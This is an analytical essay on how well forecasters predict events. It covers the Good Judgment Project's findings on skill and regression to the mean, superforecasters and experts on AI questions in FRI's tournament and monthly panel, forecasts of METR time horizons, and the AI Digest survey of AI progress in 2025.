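Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Individual foresight* after examining 9,694 forecasters from the tournament. Forecasters can improve an ordinary Brier score by waiting for more news before making their first forecast. The researchers proposed a score that accounts for when people forecast and penalises errors more heavily as a question nears its end, when forecasting should be easier. On this measure, training and teams may not have improved foresight at all.

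How serious this objection is depends on what the forecasts are for. A forecaster who was right in March and wrong in May does badly on the new score, and Schuler and colleagues argue that such a person was probably lucky in March. But someone who has to make a decision in March cares most about the early forecast. The benefits of training and teams therefore depend on the choice of score, which most accounts of the project don't make clear.

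### How much of the skill lasted

Mellers and colleagues also combined the measures in one statistical model. The model's multiple correlation is the correlation between people's actual accuracy and the model's estimate of it.

| Information in the model | Multiple correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training and teamwork | 0.34 | 12% |
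| Updating and time spent | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of these | 0.64 | 41% |

The separate shares add up to more than 41% because they overlap. For instance, more intelligent and knowledgeable people updated more often. If you already know how often a person updates and how long they spend, the tests add little, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.58.

Kokotajlo compares the model's 0.64 with a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. The second figure is more impressive because it relates one year's results to those of a later year. The model was fitted to existing results, and Mellers and colleagues note that its correlation would be lower on new data. It also used behaviour from the same period as the accuracy it was explaining.

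A correlation below 1 also means that the best forecasters should, on average, score closer to the average the next year, an effect called regression to the mean. Every score contains some luck, and the people at the top of a ranking usually had more than their share. They are still skilled the next year, but they usually won't be as lucky. With a correlation of 0.65, a person who was two standard deviations better than average should be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next year.

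Superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, despite the expected regression to the mean, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), another paper from the project. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next.

The 70% figure is surprisingly high. If scores follow a bell curve and have a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% should be in the top 2% again the next year. For 70% to stay, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The likely explanation is that after their first good year, the project had them work in elite teams with other excellent forecasters. The paper calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". The 70% is therefore not good evidence of how well a forecaster would keep up their record alone.

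Even 0.65 may be too high. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's rankings in successive seasons. When they instead split the same people's questions at random, so that both halves came from the same period, the correlation was 0.74. They conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. At a correlation of 0.4, someone two standard deviations above average in one season should expect to be only 0.8 standard deviations above average in the next. Past rankings are therefore still useful, but less so than a title such as "superforecaster" suggests.

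### Past results compared with tests

A fair comparison of tests with past results has to use both to predict a separate set of forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, did this with a later IARPA tournament. The 2018 season had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. The 2019 season had 398 questions and 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

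It is harder to estimate skill from past forecasts than it may seem, because people answer different questions at different times. Himmelstein and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest compared each person's accuracy with other people's on the same question. A more careful one also allowed for how much time was left before the question closed. The most elaborate came from educational testing, where some exam questions distinguish strong from weak students better than others. Its model of a forecast's accuracy was

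accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ + error

Here t is the time left, and the first two terms give the accuracy expected of an average forecaster. That accuracy is close to b₀ long before the question closes and rises to b₁ when it closes, at a speed set by c. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how strongly the question separates skilled from unskilled forecasters. A good forecast is therefore stronger evidence of skill when λ is high, and almost no evidence when λ is near zero.

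For the 2018 volunteers, Himmelstein and colleagues estimated skill from the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to decide how much weight to give each kind of information, and tested the resulting predictions of accuracy on the last 64. They did the same in 2019 with more questions. The table shows how well these predictions correlated with people's actual accuracy on the final set.

| Information used | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid participants |
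|---|---|---|
| Psychological and knowledge tests | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past results, simplest method | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past results, allowing for time left | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Past results, most elaborate method | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Most elaborate method plus tests | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Adding tests to a good measure of past results did not improve the predictions in either season. In 2018 only the most elaborate measure of past results predicted significantly better than the tests, but in 2019 all three measures did. The 2019 participants had fuller records because they had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, while the average 2018 volunteer answered only about 14 questions.

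Tests are most useful before a person has a track record. In both seasons, past performance predicted accuracy better than tests did once about 20 questions had closed. Among the volunteers, the most informative part of past performance was at first the number of forecasts a person had made, and past accuracy became more informative only after about 40 questions. Someone with two or three celebrated predictions is far short of both thresholds.

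Some traits also predicted accuracy in one group but not the other. Education was the best early predictor among the volunteers but was useless among the paid participants, only 11% of whom had a degree. Active open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.20 in 2018 but hardly at all in 2019. The answers to its eight items were barely consistent with each other in 2019, so the questionnaire may have failed to measure the trait in that group.

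Overconfidence on the political knowledge quiz was a more consistent sign of poor forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.14 in both seasons. To measure it, the researchers asked people how sure they were of each answer and compared their average confidence with the share they got right. A quiz like this takes minutes, but the correlation is too weak for us to infer much about any individual.

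### Later reviews and a one-hour test

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasters' characteristics and their accuracy from 16 papers. The median absolute correlation was 0.20 for measures that did not use past accuracy. Intelligence tests generally had correlations between 0.15 and 0.30. In their own analysis of the Good Judgment Project, having an advanced degree had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy, and self-rated expertise had a correlation of 0.00. Forecasters who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate.

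In the geopolitical tournaments, the best forecasters stood out mainly by their discrimination, meaning how well they told likely events from unlikely ones. Discrimination on one half of the questions correlated at 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of the volunteers were already fairly well calibrated, so there was more to gain from better discrimination.

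Forecasters' written explanations also contain some clues to their accuracy. In two sets of forecasts, people were more accurate if they more often mentioned comparison classes (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32) or weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28). Those who wrote more about the future were less accurate, perhaps because they were telling a story about what might happen instead of checking what usually happens. A reader can look for these features in an article by someone with no scored forecasts, although the correlations come from tournaments that rewarded accuracy and may not hold for writers who want to persuade.

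Researchers can estimate people's accuracy before any question has an answer by measuring how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. In the Good Judgment Project data, the closeness of people's first forecasts to the crowd's correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy on other questions. No other measure that didn't require answers worked as well. The method works because a crowd's average is usually fairly accurate, so people far from it are usually wrong. But it gives a low rating to someone who disagrees with the crowd and is right, and if a whole community shares a mistake, it gives the highest ratings to the people who share it most closely.

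The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, has tried to replace months of forecasting with a short test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024), by a team led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. This implies a correlation of 0.87, far higher than any of those above. The test includes real forecasting questions, so it measures a short track record as well as ability. People must also wait a month or more for their results, until the answers to those questions are known.

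The cognitive tasks, which give an immediate result, are less accurate than the whole test. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, writing under the same title, reports that the whole test explains over 60% of the variation and the cognitive tasks alone about 40%. The 60% and 75% may come from different versions of the analysis. Even 40% implies a correlation of about 0.63, well above the 0.2 or so from the older tests. The correlation may be higher because these tasks resemble forecasting more closely. In one, people revise a probability when they receive new information. Another tests whether they mistake 9 in 100 for a bigger chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1.

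The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. If the same share holds in a population where 2% are superforecasters, they make up only about 5% of its top quarter. An organisation could sensibly use the test to shorten a long list of applicants, then track the forecasts of those who remain. However, the top 20% of people tested forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters did, so forecasting at that level may be less rare than the original 2% suggests.

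### How far the results reach

The people in these studies had chosen to spend their spare time forecasting, or were paid to do it regularly. They knew someone would score their forecasts, and most could revise them whenever they liked. Newspaper columnists and company founders have different incentives, and we don't know whether the same traits predict accuracy among people who also want attention, investment or votes.

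Most tournament questions closed within a few months. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but 300 days is still less than a year. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five or more. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts who were better calibrated on short-term questions also tended to be better calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53. Some of the skill may therefore carry over to longer forecasts, but this correlation is much less evidence than hundreds of questions would provide.

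The questions also suited the methods that forecasters learned in the project. Wars, elections and changes of leader have happened many times, so a forecaster can look up how often they occur. A new technology may have few close comparisons, or several that point to different answers. Frequent, small updates worked well in politics but might be too slow for AI, where one new model can change the outlook in a week. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results apply to other subjects, particularly those that forecasters know well. Researchers have since tested superforecasters on questions about AI.

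People also disagree about how much better superforecasters are than a good average of many ordinary forecasts. Tetlock has said that ordinary teams beat a simple crowd average by about 10%, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat those markets by 15% to 30%. If these are all reductions in the Brier score on comparable questions, superforecaster teams had a score 39% to 50% lower than the simple average did.

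This compares a crowd of separate individuals with selected people who also worked together, so it doesn't show how much selection alone helps. Himmelstein and colleagues came closer to measuring that by giving more weight to better forecasters in an ordinary crowd. On the scale used here, the best weighting improved the crowd's Brier score by 13% in 2018 (from 0.136 to 0.118) and by 5% in 2019 (from 0.170 to 0.162). These gains are smaller partly because the tournament had far fewer people to choose from, and because giving better forecasters more weight is less selective than using only the top 2%.

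Tetlock also said that the project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence services by 25% to 30%, even though the market's professional analysts had access to secret information. But the comparison was between a well-designed combination of many forecasts and one particular market, whose analysts may have had little time or reason to trade. According to Kokotajlo, the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best individual superforecasters. Specialised AI systems now come close to superforecasters' scores on one public index.

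## Superforecasters and AI experts on the same AI questions

Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, on questions that mostly closed within a few months. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about AI and other possible threats to humanity, some of them about outcomes decades away. Enough of those questions have now resolved to compare the two groups. Since 2025 the institute has also run a larger panel that answers new questions about AI every month.

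### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree about which group was larger.

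According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to debate. Later, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after another round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

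*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so on distant questions participants also predicted what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it rewards them for understanding other people's beliefs, which may be wrong.

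Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run danger from AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, and less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That is easier to do when no result will come soon enough to show that anyone was wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

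A more charitable explanation is that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, even though they disagreed strongly about the risk of extinction. If both sides expect much the same from the next few years, neither has much evidence that would change the other's mind.

### Four results that both groups thought unlikely

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI systems' test results. Three were about performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that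 superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these four results less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were further off each time. How much this counts against them depends on how closely related the results were.

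If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, suppose a single cause drove all four results, so that if AI won gold at the Olympiad, it would also do this well on the other three tests. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts, and the results would favour the experts' view by only 3.7 to 1.

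The second set of figures is probably closer to the truth, because the same general improvement in language models raised all these scores.

The experts may have come closer on the AI questions because they knew more about AI, or simply because they expected more from whichever technology they studied. The tournament's climate questions give some support to the second explanation. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

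Two climate questions are too few to settle whether knowledge explains the experts' better AI forecasts, and different people study hydrogen and language models. But if knowledge does explain those forecasts, we still need to explain why it did not help with hydrogen.

The comparison also depends on a small number of AI specialists. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, an analysis of the tournament's questions about AI spending and algorithms, pooled the AI specialists with other experts because so few of them had answered. These specialists had also chosen to spend months discussing threats to humanity, which many AI researchers would not have done. The 24.6% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher would have said in 2022. Grace's much larger survey from the same summer found that AI researchers also tended to predict milestones later than they happened.

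In some other contests, experts did worse than forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021. They underestimated it. In the follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it even more. So it isn't clear that AI experts reliably answer such questions better than good generalists. In both cases, though, the two groups erred in the same direction.

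### Why skill at forecasting politics did not help more

The superforecasters had beaten thousands of people at predicting wars and elections, but they still underestimated AI. One possible reason is that they usually start from similar past cases. In 2022 there were few precedents for how quickly language models would improve, and the earlier decades of AI had included many disappointments.

The tournament also took away one of the superforecasters' main advantages, which is frequent updating. Nobody could revise a forecast after 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost three years before the Olympiad result. The tournament therefore tested how well people could forecast from one fixed date, as anyone choosing a degree or passing a law has to do, but not how quickly they would have noticed that AI was progressing faster than they expected.

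Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate one about 55% of the time, so knowing someone's group would help very little in predicting their accuracy.

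Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this gap may reflect effort as well as ability, since the tournament participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

But the typical participant failed to beat two rules that require no judgement. One rule was to predict no change, and the other was to predict that the current trend would continue. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to simple rules like these. According to the institute, the rules did well in 2025 partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

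This is less embarrassing on AI than on the other subjects. Assuming no change would have been wrong for all four AI results, so that rule's good record must come from the other subjects. The overall scores don't show how well trend extrapolation did on AI alone.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. On AI, however, most people's errors were in the same direction, and averaging a group at 9.7% with a group at 24.6% cannot give a forecast above 24.6%.

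### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. These short-run scores therefore give little reason to favour one view of the long-run risks over another.

This result is weaker than it sounds. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose they were about as reliable as the season-to-season rankings in the geopolitical tournaments, which correlated at around 0.4. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would then appear as only about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Most of the questions were also not about AI, so someone could have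 predicted AI's progress perfectly and still had a mediocre total score.

Even a clear correlation would have been indirect evidence, since accurate forecasters can share a mistaken view of events that no one has experience predicting. But given this finding, neither side can strongly claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

More questions will resolve in 2030. For one, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups considered that outcome very likely. People will be tempted to say the superforecasters were vindicated if he doesn't, but the result would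 be almost no evidence for their view over the experts'.

### A panel that answers every month

One-off tournaments can't show how people change their minds. The institute began surveying a standing group in June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's launch report, describes the panel as a way to track what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI and why. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and most of the economists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

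The panel has many more AI specialists than the 2022 tournament had, so it is better suited to finding differences between kinds of expert. The first three rounds of questions showed hardly any. The institute compared each pair of professions on each suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company staff are enthusiastic.

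Superforecasters and experts also mostly agreed. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Where they differed, the superforecasters expected less progress 86% of the time, as they had in 2022.

Individual experts disagreed with each other much more than the groups did. Asked whether AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the median expert gave a probability of 60%, the most confident quarter at least 81%, and the least confident quarter 30% or less. If the panel's rules count the problem that AI solved in autumn 2026, the squared error is 0.16 for the median expert, at most 0.04 for the most confident quarter, and at least 0.49 for the least confident quarter. This is only one question, but the scores on it distinguish between people in the same profession far better than their job titles do.

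### A vote share reported as a probability

The launch report originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030 as the best match for the world at that time, not how likely the scenario was.

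The share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario is different from the probability of rapid progress, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from a forecast that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 9% to choose it if it doesn't. The panellist should answer about 23% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 9%). Another panellist who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 23% of colleagues to say it was, would give the same answer.

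A reader raised the problem online in November 2025, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail and discussed it with the institute. By 25 November the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not affect the forecasts, but anyone who had quoted the original sentence had repeated a probability that nobody gave.

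A later question about AGI avoided this mistake by asking how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI meant a commercially available system that could do at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050.

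That date is also easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For someone who gave exactly those answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The median expert also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it came at all, which works out at 60% overall. The chance would therefore reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

### Superforecasters changed their minds more

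The panel answered the AGI question in its eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares some of that round's answers with the same people's answers from about nine months earlier. Both times, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

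| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. Their median date for AGI, if it happened at all, was now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Their revision fits the evidence from the geopolitical tournaments that good forecasters keep revising. It could also mean that they started too low and had further to move. If they keep moving towards the experts, that would suggest they respond too slowly to news about AI, but one change over nine months is too little to show such a habit.

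Most panelists changed their minds less than these averages might suggest. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

### Forecasting METR's 80% time horizon

The spring 2026 round also asked panellists to forecast something that would be known much sooner, the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. METR runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

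The 80% horizon can be far shorter than the more widely quoted 50% horizon because it requires more reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By 20 April 2026, when the panel's survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

The table compares the panel's median forecasts with projections in which the horizon keeps growing from that point at one of its two past rates. Both rates come from the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends.

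| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Even chance of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2026 are almost exactly what the older, slower rate would give, although horizons had been doubling every four months since the middle of 2024. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast. With more than seven months of the year left, the horizon would have to grow by 10% to reach the experts' median and by 13% to reach the superforecasters'.

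The forecasts for the 8-hour mark are more surprising. The AI experts' medians, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours at some point in 2030, imply that the horizon would take roughly two and a half to three years to double, instead of four to seven months. The superforecasters' medians imply a milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months. Medians across many people may not describe what any one panellist believed, but both groups seem to have expected a slowdown that had not yet appeared in the data.

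They may have had good reasons. A trend can stop, and a forecaster also has to consider whether METR will be able to measure an 8-hour horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks introduced that January had only 31 that took people eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks were included, so forecasting the horizon partly means forecasting which tasks METR will use.

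Those choices have since changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new round's tasks are estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The panel's question runs to the end of December, and people could disagree about the answer unless its rules specify which set of tasks counts.

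This panel also forecast a score of 14% on hard programming problems, which GPT-5.2 soon beat with 33%, but the difference comes down to a few tasks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set contained just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

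Even a perfect forecast of the 80% horizon would not show how much real work AI can do, because METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

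## A survey of 421 people on AI progress in 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey that anyone could take, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose its panellists for their jobs or past accuracy. People answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. For every question, they predicted how things would stand at the end of 2025, so the organisers could compare the answers with events about a year later.

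The survey had 421 respondents. Its organisers advertised it on X, through a mailing list and among people they knew (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Some well-known AI researchers posted their own forecasts, and their followers may have read these before answering, so the responses are not fully independent.

They were also unrepresentative of wider opinion about AI. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half the group expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The AI researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2023 had put a similar milestone at 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest group saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad,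 such as human extinction.

### Forecasts and outcomes

AI Digest asked about five benchmarks related to AI research. It also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four dangers from its models, on a scale from low to critical. The last two questions were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name computers or technology when the polling company Gallup asks for the country's most important problem.

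| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
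| Cybersecurity danger | Low | 60% chance of rising to medium | Rose |
| Danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance of rising to high | Rose |
| Danger from AI acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance of rising to medium | Rose |
| Danger from AI persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of rising to high | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
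| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, but on FrontierMath this was partly luck, because the result depended on when the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The overall median fell between the two, almost exactly on the right answer.

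Some of the outcomes are also less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to 13. A major update in July 2025 also changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so people were partly forecasting a different test from the one used to settle the question. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested models might have scored higher.

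The forecasts of OpenAI's danger ratings are even harder to assess. On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of that comes from the weapons question. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said they would treat this question as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it measured the danger, but the final results count it as a yes. Without that question, the score would be 0.14. Whether the score is good or bad therefore depends on how one question was resolved, and neither score is much evidence of skill.

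### What people's reasons show about their errors

Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world quantities partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so a forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low, while a revenue forecast can be too low by any amount.

Benchmarks differ less from everything else than they seem to, because the median forecaster also underestimated progress on Cybench, expecting a rise of 27 points, 57% of the actual rise. For revenue, the expected rise was 44% of the actual rise.

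A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Part of the error came from the survey itself, because AI Digest had told people that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If people had added the same 27 points to 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, halving the error.

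People overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. They argued that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly to the maximum once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80%. Probably only 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, and the many models Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems. Sound arguments can still produce a forecast that is seven points too high, so Epoch AI doesn't think the group as a whole should change its views much.

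The revenue question also used an outdated starting value. Its $4.7 billion total included OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point and reduced the error from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many people had written that they expected it to double or triple.

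Some respondents may have thought the question was about revenue for the whole of 2025, which would be lower. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant full-year revenue, and the rest were vague. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, admitted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question this way, but she had multiplied the starting value by a growth rate, so the misreading probably made no difference. Other respondents may also have based their forecasts on the starting value. The first seven forecasters on Metaculus' copy of the question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024), had a median of $15.7 billion, nearly the same as the survey's.

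Respondents seem to have focused on one half of OpenAI's rule on weapons. A model would reach the high rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave someone with basic training enough help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that the first condition was unlikely to be met, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met.

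The forecasts of public concern were too high for a simpler reason. Epoch AI suspects that most people picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The few who said more than 5% often expected job losses or safety fears to draw public attention. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were closer, with odds that put the median at about 1% in *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem before 2026?*

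### Earlier forecasts erred in other directions

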